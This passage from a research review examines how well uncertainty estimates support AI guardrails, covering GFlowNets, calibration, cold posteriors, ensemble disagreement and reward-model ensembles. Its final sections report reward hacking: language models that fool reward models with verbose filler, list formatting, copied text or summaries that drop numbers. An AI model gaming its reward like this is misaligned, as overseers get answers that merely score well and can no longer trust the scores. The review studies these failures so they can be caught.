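*GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) introduces the principle with the simpler task of estimating an average over too many possibilities to list. A network trained on random draws with a squared-error loss will learn the average. For the hospital server, a network trained on the harm probabilities of theories drawn from the posterior would learn to output the average risk, about 1.9%, in a single step. But training first requires draws that include the alarm theory in proportion to its posterior probability.

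A GFlowNet builds each theory step by step. Take the version of the server example with two claims, that the server is connected to patients' monitors and that it sends alarms. "Both" has a posterior probability of 2%, "neither" 97%, and each of the two mixed theories 0.5%. Say the evidence is 0.1, which makes the scores 0.002, 0.097, 0.0005 and 0.0005. The network chooses whether to include the first claim and then whether to include the second. It draws theories correctly if, for every theory,

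Z × (probability of the steps taken) = score of the finished theory

where Z is a number that the network learns along with the steps. When the condition holds everywhere, Z equals the evidence. Here the network should include the connection 2.5% of the time and then add the alarms 80% of the time. For "both", the left side is 0.1 × 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.002, as required. The second step can depend on the first, so a GFlowNet can represent correlations that a mean-field approximation loses.

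Often several sequences of steps lead to the same theory. The general condition, called trajectory balance, divides the score among them:

Z × P(steps) = score × P(steps traced backward from the theory)

The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides, so it is zero when they are equal.

### How a theory stays undiscovered

The loss counts only the theories that come up during training. Suppose the network in the server example has stopped including the connection. It draws "neither" 99.5% of the time and "alarms only" 0.5% of the time, and its Z is 0.0975. The balance condition then holds exactly for both theories it draws, so its training loss is zero. Yet it never draws theories that hold 2.5% of the posterior probability, including the dangerous one. The only sign of this is that Z is 2.5% too low, and normally nobody knows what Z should be.

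A real network gives every step some probability, but that probability may be too low. If the network includes the connection once in a million draws, 100,000 draws have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. *Trajectory balance* (2022) notes that a GFlowNet is guaranteed to sample correctly at the global minimum of the loss, when the training draws can reach every theory. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as unclear how well the method works with limited training. According to *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025), the number of draws needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the mismatch between the training draws and the target.

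Designers usually add random steps to improve exploration. If 10% of steps are random, each of two options comes up at least 5% of the time, which is often enough to find one missing claim. But if a dangerous theory differs in ten claims from the theories the network usually samples, the guaranteed minimum chance of reaching it in one attempt is only 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of failure on a target with two rings of high-scoring points, where a GFlowNet with random steps put most of its probability on one ring and too little on the other.

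One remedy is to add a second GFlowNet that explores for the first. The second learns to avoid objects that the first already samples often enough, and to sample neglected ones in proportion to their scores. The first then trains on samples from both. In tests such as designing peptides and bit sequences, this method found diverse high-scoring objects faster than earlier methods and approximated the target better. But the second GFlowNet also learns from its own samples, so it too must find a distant theory by chance before it can learn that the theory scores well.

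Exploration doesn't have to reach every theory if the network generalizes. A network that has learned how two claims interact in some theories may give sensible probabilities to combinations it has never drawn. Hu, Jain and colleagues expect GFlowNets to have this advantage over Markov chain Monte Carlo in problems that are hard to explore (*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, 2023). Generalization would help least with a danger unlike anything in the training draws.

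### Measured departures from the target

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, studied how violations of the balance conditions affect what a GFlowNet draws. The damage from an error at one step depends on how much probability passes through that step. In the server example, halving the probability of including the connection would halve the probability of every theory in which the server is connected. Halving the probability of adding alarms afterward would halve that of only one theory. Weighting the steps differently in the loss made training faster on two of the researchers' four test problems and had little effect on the other two.

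Some errors come from the network's design. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use graph neural networks, which cannot distinguish certain different additions to a graph and so must give them the same probability. In tests with two possible graphs, whose target probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9, an ordinary GFlowNet of this kind could only draw each half the time, however long it trained. A modified version that also used the resulting graphs learned the right probabilities. For trees, which are graphs without loops, the ordinary design can provably approximate any target distribution.

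They also found that a wrong sampler can score 100% on a common accuracy measure. The measure divides the average reward of the sampler's draws by the average reward under the target, and caps the result at 100%. If the reward is the posterior probability in the server example with three theories, correct draws have an average reward of 0.817. A sampler that never draws the alarm theory but is otherwise correct averages 0.833, so it scores 100%.

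In experiments on sets, multisets and DNA sequences, da Silva and colleagues trained GFlowNet variants without tying their final step to the reward, which provably makes them sample from the wrong distribution. These variants scored 100% on every task they were tested on, while a standard GFlowNet that came much closer to the target distribution scored 94%, 81% and 97%. The variants also found more of the high-reward objects on sets and multisets. Someone looking for promising drugs might prefer them, but a guardrail needs the right probabilities, including for theories with low scores. The researchers propose a better measure, which compares probabilities within small random groups of objects.

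### Causal graphs

Hu and colleagues cite work by Tristan Deleu and colleagues that uses GFlowNets to sample Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose arrows show how variables depend on one another. When the arrows stand for causes, it can matter to keep several candidate graphs. If two quantities A and B always rise and fall together, "A causes B" and "B causes A" can fit the observations equally well, but they predict different results if an agent changes B. A sampler that has found only one of these graphs could predict passive observations perfectly and still assign complete certainty to the effect of changing B, without any evidence about that effect.

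On small problems, researchers can check such a sampler against the exact posterior. A computer can list all 29,281 directed graphs without cycles on five variables, but ten variables allow about 4 × 10^18, which is too many to list. Deleu and colleagues' first sampler used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so the limit that da Silva and colleagues proved for graph neural networks doesn't directly apply to it. Whether the sampler can find every important graph still depends on which graphs it draws in training.

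### Chains of reasoning in language models

Hu and colleagues applied GFlowNets to the reasoning of language models. They treat the chain of reasoning between a given question and answer as unknown. Under the language model, a chain's posterior probability is proportional to the probability of the question, chain and answer together. The model can compute this probability for any one chain, but summing it over all possible chains is infeasible. A GFlowNet objective trains a copy of the model to sample chains in proportion to that probability. Training uses chains from the current copy, from the same copy with its sampling randomness altered, and from a store of earlier chains.

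The researchers first tested the method on generating random whole numbers from 0 to 100, where the target distribution was known to be uniform. The original 6-billion-parameter model strongly favored some numbers, with a KL divergence of 3.37 nats from the target. GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001 nats. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model produced valid numbers, but their distribution was still highly skewed. When every valid number earns the same reward, spreading the answers evenly does not increase the expected reward.

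In a second experiment, the model solved addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. Its training problems contained three or four numbers. The table gives the share of new problems it answered correctly.

| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 72% | 20% | 13% |
| Maximizing reward | 31% | 14% | 6% |
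| GFlowNet | 95% | 75% | 41% |

In classifying film reviews as subjective or objective, GFlowNet training also beat ordinary supervised training with 10 labeled examples (71% against 64%) and with 20 (81% against 69%), but not with 50 (88% against 90%). For each review, the model drew ten chains of reasoning and took the majority answer. Ten draws may be enough for a good vote, but they would usually miss an explanation that has a 2% probability.

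Higher accuracy on these tasks is evidence that the reasoning is useful, but it does not show that the posterior is correct, because only the random-number task compared the model's draws with a known distribution. Hu and colleagues say that exploration remains an open problem, especially for more complex reasoning. In the arithmetic experiment, they put 50 worked solutions into the store of chains before training, so the model did not have to discover good reasoning entirely by itself.

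Even exact inference would reproduce the language model's probabilities, including its errors. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fix hallucinations or miscalibration that come from what the model has learned. If the original model gives too little probability to text describing a danger, the exact posterior over its reasoning chains will too. They suggest that the spread of many draws could measure epistemic uncertainty, but leave this to future work.

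### From small problems to large ones

The evidence that amortized inference can find the right posterior comes mostly from problems with few unknowns or simple formulas. Mittal and colleagues compared some of their estimators with exact posteriors using a symmetric KL divergence. For the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian, the divergence was between about 0.02 and 0.04 for the estimators and 44 for the prior. For a linear regression with 100 inputs, it was about 105 for one reverse-KL estimator and 187 for the prior, so that estimator was still far from the true posterior, even though the posterior has an exact formula.

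Mittal and colleagues had no exact posterior for a neural-network classifier with 25 inputs, so they used samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo as a reference. The forward-KL estimators were about as far from these samples as the prior was, and the reverse-KL estimators were only slightly closer. The researchers call this comparison crude because Markov chain Monte Carlo is itself reliable only in the long run.

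Coverage also becomes harder to measure as the number of inferred parameters grows. Hermans and colleagues found credible regions by evaluating the posterior on a grid, and with 100 points per parameter, three parameters need a million evaluations and ten need 10^20. Only some methods can avoid the grid. They expect overconfidence to be similar or worse with more inferred parameters. Hu and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for models with more than 6 billion parameters, and think larger models might benefit more. Both could be right, since a larger model may answer more questions correctly and still give too little probability to the explanation that should have made it stop.

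## Deep networks and language models: how well their confidence matches reality

Most AI systems in use have no posterior. An ordinary neural network has a single setting of its weights and gives each answer a probability, called its confidence. A safety trigger often relies on this number alone. If the network is right less often than its confidence implies, the trigger will fire too rarely.

### Image classifiers, from 2017 to 2021

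In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the larger networks in use by then were typically poorly calibrated. They compared a 5-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer network at sorting small photographs into 100 categories. The larger network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the smaller one, because its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Most of the other networks they tested, including some that classified text, had calibration errors between 4% and 10%.

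The likely cause is the way networks train. The training loss for each image is −ln of the probability the network gives to the correct category. Once the network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. In a two-category problem, raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.999 lowers the loss on a correctly classified image from 0.105 to 0.001. It raises the loss on a misclassified image from 2.3 to 6.9, but hardly any training images are still misclassified, so the training loss barely penalizes overconfidence. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on them rose, so the network's probabilities got worse even as its accuracy improved. Deeper and wider networks had worse calibration, as did networks with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to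 have shown causation.

They also found that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number, cut the large network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. They chose the number using held-out images from the same source as the test images.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested networks on data that differed from their training data. They trained the networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on distorted ones, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. The table gives the expected calibration error across the 80 distorted test sets, where the upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the test sets exceeded.

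| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 categories): median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet (1,000 categories): median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration got worse with stronger distortion under every method, and methods that were well calibrated on ordinary photographs were usually not well calibrated on distorted ones. Temperature scaling illustrates why, because it applies the same correction to clean and blurred images. Lowering 99% confidence to 90% suits clean images on which the network is right 90% of the time, but it is too small a correction for blurred images if the network is right on only half of them. After the researchers scrambled some of the data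 in a set of 37 million online advertisements, the rescaled network's probabilities were worse than the original network's.

Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help on strongly distorted images, so the benefit did not come only from size. But even ensembles were unreliable. In one test, classifiers trained on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria also received DNA from 60 new classes. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time. A system that deferred only below 90% confidence would have let all of those errors through.

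The trend that Guo and colleagues had seen, with calibration getting worse as networks grew, had largely ended for image models by 2021. That year, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Two recent families that did not use convolutions (small filters that slide across an image) were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly as images became more distorted. One of them, the Vision Transformer, uses the same kind of architecture as language models. Within most families, larger models had slightly worse calibration on ordinary images but better calibration on heavily distorted ones.

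More training data doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their calibration errors were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The researchers suspect architecture matters more.

Minderer and colleagues also warn that expected calibration error is hard to measure. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes every prediction with 80% confidence, and the analyst sorts the predictions into bins of 25. By chance, the share of correct answers in a bin will typically differ from 80% by about 6 percentage points, so the measured error will be about 0.06 instead of zero. With 2,500 predictions per bin, it would be about 0.006. Among the networks they tested, the more accurate ones had either higher or lower calibration error depending on the number of bins. The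 ranking of model families was more robust, since two measures that don't use bins gave much the same result.

### Would exact inference cure the problem?

Exact Bayesian inference would average over every setting of a network's weights instead of keeping one or a handful. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to come as close to this as they could, however much computation it took. This form of Markov chain Monte Carlo simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose shape comes from the posterior. Recording the particle's position at regular intervals gives a series of networks.

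The computation ran on 512 specialized chips. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it took as much work as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for ordinary training. Three independent runs produced a total of 720 networks. By a standard test of convergence, the runs gave similar distributions for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, although some individual weights clearly differed. The predictions were therefore close to exact, even if the posterior over weights was not.

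On photographs like the training data, the average of these networks was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. Its calibration error was lower than a single network's and similar to that of the other methods. Individual draws could be very overconfident. For some images, one draw gave the correct category a probability near 1 and another a probability near 0. Averaging many such draws can still produce calibrated predictions.

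On distorted photographs, near-exact inference did worse than every other method in the comparison, including mean-field inference. When the distortion was severe, even a single ordinary network was more accurate. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues investigated why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). In their most striking example, the Bayesian average classified 44% of heavily pixelated images correctly, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, although the Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points better on clean images.

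In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, which is stored as zero. A weight attached to a corner pixel always multiplies zero, so the training data contain no information about it and its posterior equals its prior. Exact inference therefore draws its value at random from that prior. Suppose there are 100 such pixels and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. If the corners of a test image have a brightness of 1, each unit in the first layer receives a random extra input with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary training pushes unused weights towards zero, so the resulting network ignores the corners. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem arises with any weighted sum of inputs that is always zero in training.

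The posterior in this example is as wide as Bayes' rule requires, given a prior under which corner pixels probably matter, so it isn't underdispersed. More accurate inference under that prior would not have helped. The researchers instead propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data never vary, and it made the networks more robust.

A system that is often wrong can still defer when it should, if its confidence is low on the inputs it is likely to get wrong. Some evidence suggests that near-exact inference helps with this. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used confidence to tell familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers, near-exact inference scored 0.88 and an ensemble 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But a method designed to detect unfamiliar images scored 0.99. That method would be a better trigger for unfamiliar inputs than near-exact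 inference, which took 60 million passes through the data.

### Posteriors that predict better when they are too narrow

A year before those experiments, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported an awkward finding for anyone who wants AI systems to keep all their uncertainty. Their networks predicted better after they deliberately made the posterior too narrow. They did this with a temperature T, which is different from the one in temperature scaling:

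sharpened posterior ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A T below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which counts each piece of evidence 1/T times. In the folder example, the odds in favor of temporary files were 2 to 1, and at T = 0.2 they become 2^5, or 32 to 1. The probability of the records theory therefore falls from 33% to 3%, low enough for the guardrail to allow the deletion.

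In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, the Bayesian average at T = 1 predicted worse than a single ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy and calibration, and the benefit lasted down to 0.0001. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that several earlier papers had used cold posteriors, one of them because of a programming mistake.

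If the model and the prior were right and the inference exact, sharpening the posterior should not help. When it does help, at least one of these three assumptions must be wrong, and researchers have disagreed about which.

One possible cause is data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. The standard formula doesn't count the extra information in these copies, and a lower temperature may partly correct for that. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. In their near-exact runs on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy, though colder posteriors had slightly better calibration. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) also reports that removing augmentation nearly eliminates the effect, including in all of Wenzel and colleagues' examples.

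Another explanation is that people who build datasets tend to drop ambiguous images, which makes the labels more reliable than the model assumes. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this explains only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves more generally that a wrong model or prior produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should. Augmentation and overly clean labels could both cause underfitting, so these explanations are compatible.

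The approximation itself can also cause the cold posterior effect. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested seven practical inference methods with up to four kinds of prior on three image datasets, without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The effect was strong for mean-field methods and weak for methods that train a group of networks together and push them apart. The kind of prior made little difference. Near-exact inference had shown no such effect without augmentation, so the approximation is probably the main cause for mean-field methods. Cheng and colleagues had a limited budget for tuning and chose their settings by accuracy, which may have favored settings with worse uncertainty estimates.

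The mean-field errors that Odgers and colleagues found can produce the effect even when the model and prior are correct. In their linear models, a temperature of T multiplies every variance by T, so cooling corrects the overstated variances on familiar inputs but also shrinks those on unfamiliar inputs, which were already too small. In the earlier example with two negatively correlated weights, a temperature of 0.53 would lower the mean-field variance from 0.38 to 0.2, the correct value for familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, the reported variance would fall from a tenth of the exact value to a nineteenth.

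Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature by performance on validation data. This is sensible for predictive accuracy but risky for a safety trigger, because validation data usually resemble the training data. Choosing the temperature by performance is also tempting for agents that learn by trial and error. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that such agents performed better with colder posteriors in a set of miniature video games, even though they use their uncertainty to decide what to explore.

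### Larger networks that disagree less

Ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty by how much their members' predictions disagree. Designers use this method with image classifiers and with the reward models that score a language model's answers. It works only if networks that have learned different things give different predictions.

In principle, larger networks should have more epistemic uncertainty because, as *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) explains, a model with more parameters can usually fit the same data in more ways. But Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that measured disagreement can shrink as networks get wider, and cites other evidence of the same pattern in simple networks.

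Kirsch's explanation starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If the predictions of individual networks have variance v, the averages of groups of M networks have variance v/M. With 64 networks in each group, the standard deviation between groups is an eighth of that between single networks. The networks within each group still disagree, but comparing the groups' averages doesn't reveal this. Kirsch confirmed the effect with 24 image classifiers. As the groups grew, their disagreement about pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, almost vanished, and disagreement became slightly less effective for detecting such pictures.

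Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble, with its many units averaging over different solutions. In an experiment on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less while their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also divided large networks into smaller ones and recovered some of the missing disagreement, including in Vision Transformers. This supports the idea, but Kirsch acknowledges other explanations are possible.

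The loss would affect averaging and worst-case guardrails differently. Suppose one of 25 small networks predicts a 90% chance of harm and the other 24 predict none. The average is 3.6%, and the highest estimate is 90%. If a wide network averaged 25 such predictions internally, it would report 3.6%, and so would other wide networks like it. An averaging guardrail's estimate would stay the same, but a worst-case guardrail's would fall from 90% to 3.6%.

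Disagreement remains a useful signal as it shrinks. In the experiment with handwritten digits, wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, even though the gap in average uncertainty between the two was smaller. Unfamiliar images still ranked as more uncertain than familiar ones. But if designers choose a fixed threshold for a small model and keep it for a larger one, the larger model's uncertainty might never reach it. Ordinary calibration tests would probably not reveal this problem. Kirsch suggests that the same internal averaging may be why larger models appear better calibrated.

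### Language models before and after post-training

Language models can express confidence through the probability they assign to the words of an answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test, or through a statement in the answer, such as "I am 80% sure." The two can differ, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can affect both.

Before post-training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models at this stage were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model's expected calibration error on part of a standard exam-style test rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

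Reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, does not reward correct probabilities. Suppose a model correctly gives answer B a 60% chance of being right and answer C a 40% chance. If it earns a point for each correct answer, it scores highest on average by always choosing B. Training then pushes the probability of writing B towards 100%, although the chance that B is right is still 60%. The model may still contain information about its uncertainty, but the probabilities of its words no longer reflect it.

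Some of the calibration lost in post-training is easy to restore. Kadavath and colleagues restored fairly good calibration on several tests by rescaling a post-trained model's probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked post-trained models to state their confidence. The stated figures were usually better calibrated than the models' word probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

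Stated confidence can also be badly wrong. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of the time to answer very difficult questions and say how sure they were. The models answered few questions correctly but usually stated high confidence, and their calibration errors were above 70%. The test makes overconfidence look worse than it would on typical questions, because they had removed questions that existing models could answer. But a system meant to defer or refuse when unsure also has to work on the hardest questions.

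Training models to solve problems by reasoning at length can also worsen their calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found this effect when reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. When they also rewarded accurate statements of confidence, calibration improved without a loss of accuracy. Reinforcement learning can therefore avoid poor calibration, but only if the reward depends on the stated confidence.

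### How often models guess when they do not know

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests encourage guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses gets the highest score. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

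The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this behavior with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The highest of these leading models' rates is about fifteen times the lowest.

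These rates measure a model's behavior, not its uncertainty. Two models could assign identical probabilities to every answer and still guess at very different rates, because one answers whenever its confidence is above 20% and the other only when it is above 90%. A model could also have a high rate because it is overconfident. Designers could fix a low threshold by raising it, but that would do little about overconfidence.

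A lower guessing rate also doesn't mean a model's answers are more reliable. Suppose model A answers 80% of all questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest. It gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, so about 11% of the answers it gives are wrong. Model B answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on only 11% of the rest. It gives wrong answers to 6.6% of all questions, but about 14% of the answers it gives are wrong, because it answers fewer questions. Someone who wants a system to stop when it doesn't know would prefer B, while someone who can't check the answers might prefer A.

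### What a good average can hide

Guo and colleagues suggest that people who use AI for high-risk decisions should look at the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, as well as the expected calibration error. The maximum would reveal a dangerous group of actions if the group had its own bin, but dangerous actions can share a bin with safe ones. Suppose a guardrail rates 10,000 actions at a 1% risk of harm, and 100 of them do cause harm, so the gap in that bin is zero. 9,900 of the actions might be routine, with a true risk of 0.2%, while the other 100 are unfamiliar and have a true risk of 80%. The guardrail would be perfectly calibrated by both measures and would allow all 10,000 actions.

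Testing only a model's most likely answer can also miss errors in the probabilities it gives the other answers. Minderer and colleagues, like most researchers, check whether the most likely category is right as often as its probability implies. In the hospital example, the exact probabilities were 90% for an idle server, 8% for backups and 2% for alarms. A network that reported 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% would do equally well on that check, since its probability for the idle server is the same. But its estimate of the average risk of a restart would be 0.2% instead of 1.9%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the restart.

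The harm a mistake causes also matters. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate model with a better calibrated one when each could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty unless the models declined more than 70% of cases. That comparison treats every wrong answer as equally harmful, which is reasonable for sorting photographs but not for deciding whether to restart a server that might carry patients' alarms.

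Rare cases may not appear in the test. If one action in 100,000 is as dangerous as that restart, a random test of 10,000 actions has about a 90% chance of containing none. The measured calibration would then be the same whether the guardrail gives such an action a 90% or a 0.1% risk of harm.

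## Safety triggers tested: reward models, robots and abstaining systems

A calibration score measures how good a system's probabilities are, but not whether the system holds back when it should. To test that, researchers have to connect an uncertainty estimate to a decision and count the bad decisions that still get made. They have done this mostly with reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers as people would. Developers use the scores to choose among answers or to train the language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

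A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. A language model trained to get high scores can drift towards answers unlike that data, which score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, an overtrained model wrote at great length about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model scored this text at 7.1, while a much larger model that stood in for human judgment scored it at −0.9. A rule that marks down uncertain scores could have caught the answer if the reward model's uncertainty about such text was high.

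### Does disagreement reveal errors?

The usual estimate of a reward model's uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble. Gleave and Irving tested this estimate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), using pairs of summaries labeled with people's preferences. Each ensemble member was a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialized final layer, trained on its own random sample of the pairs.

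Gleave and Irving tested a system that asked for help when unsure. From each batch of 16 random comparisons, it requested a human label for the one it was least sure about, until it had 4,096 labels. This worked no better than choosing comparisons at random, whether the system picked those with predictions closest to 50–50 or those on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. Yet the ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated. A prediction near 50–50 may only mean that people are split, in which case another label teaches the system little. Gleave and Irving cite earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, in which a similar method reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks.

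To find out what had gone wrong, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labelers with a reward model trained on all the data. They knew this model's exact probabilities, so they could measure the ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between the error and the members' disagreement was about 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42. They concluded that the uncertainty estimates were poor, explaining at most 13% of the variance in the error.

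A correlation of 0.36 is only weak evidence that the ensemble estimated uncertainty poorly, because even perfect estimates don't reveal how large a particular error will be. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve that is twice as wide for half of the comparisons as for the other half, and an ensemble identifies the two halves perfectly. The rank correlation between its uncertainty and the size of its errors would still be only about 0.35. The low correlation could therefore mean that the ensemble was poor or that the comparisons didn't differ much in difficulty. The improvement with more members suggests that small ensembles lose some of the signal, and most later studies use about five members.

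This experiment comes closer than most to isolating inference error because the labels came from another reward model instead of inconsistent people, and the main test data resembled the training data. But Gleave and Irving had no exact posterior for comparison, so nobody knows what correlation exact inference would have reached.

### Marking down disputed answers

Disagreement among reward models can also lower an answer's score directly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of five reward models. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table shows all three applied to invented answers, three in total, with a multiple of 0.5.

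| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flawed, and one member scores it low | 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Flawed, and every member scores it high | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Choosing by the mean would favor the disputed answer over the sound one, and both cautious rules would prevent that. None of the rules helps with the last answer.

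Coste and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences from a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model, then used the gold model to judge the results. In their simplest test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the system returned the one with the highest combined score. As the number of answers grew, the gold score never began to fall under either cautious rule, but it did fall under the mean when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. All three ensemble rules beat single reward models, by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with the wrong labels mixed in.

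Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly hurt performance. With wrong labels in the data, disagreement among the members grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean reward, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty, evidently because that penalty kept the language model away from answers the members disagreed on.

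The wrong labels in this study were random, so they didn't favor any particular kind of answer. Human raters can have consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, and every member of an ensemble would learn them.

### Mistakes that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) worked with human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and turned each one into five reward models. They did this at three model sizes and for three tasks, two in summarization and one in helpful conversation.

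The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on familiar data but often disagreed on new answers. In two of the tasks, when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models from the same run agreed more often, and they scored the answers the others picked too highly. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that their results were weak because all their ensemble members started from the same pretrained model.

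Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs also worked better. On one summarization task, answers chosen with a single large reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. The cautious ways of combining scores, which had worked well for Coste and colleagues, gave little or no advantage here. Taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the lowest score was worse than the alternatives.

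During reinforcement learning, even the more diverse ensembles let some reward hacks through:

- In helpful conversation, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half. In the human data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

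In each case all the members gave high scores, so there was no disagreement to act on. A judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models also missed some of the hacking. A different language model, not trained on that data, detected more.

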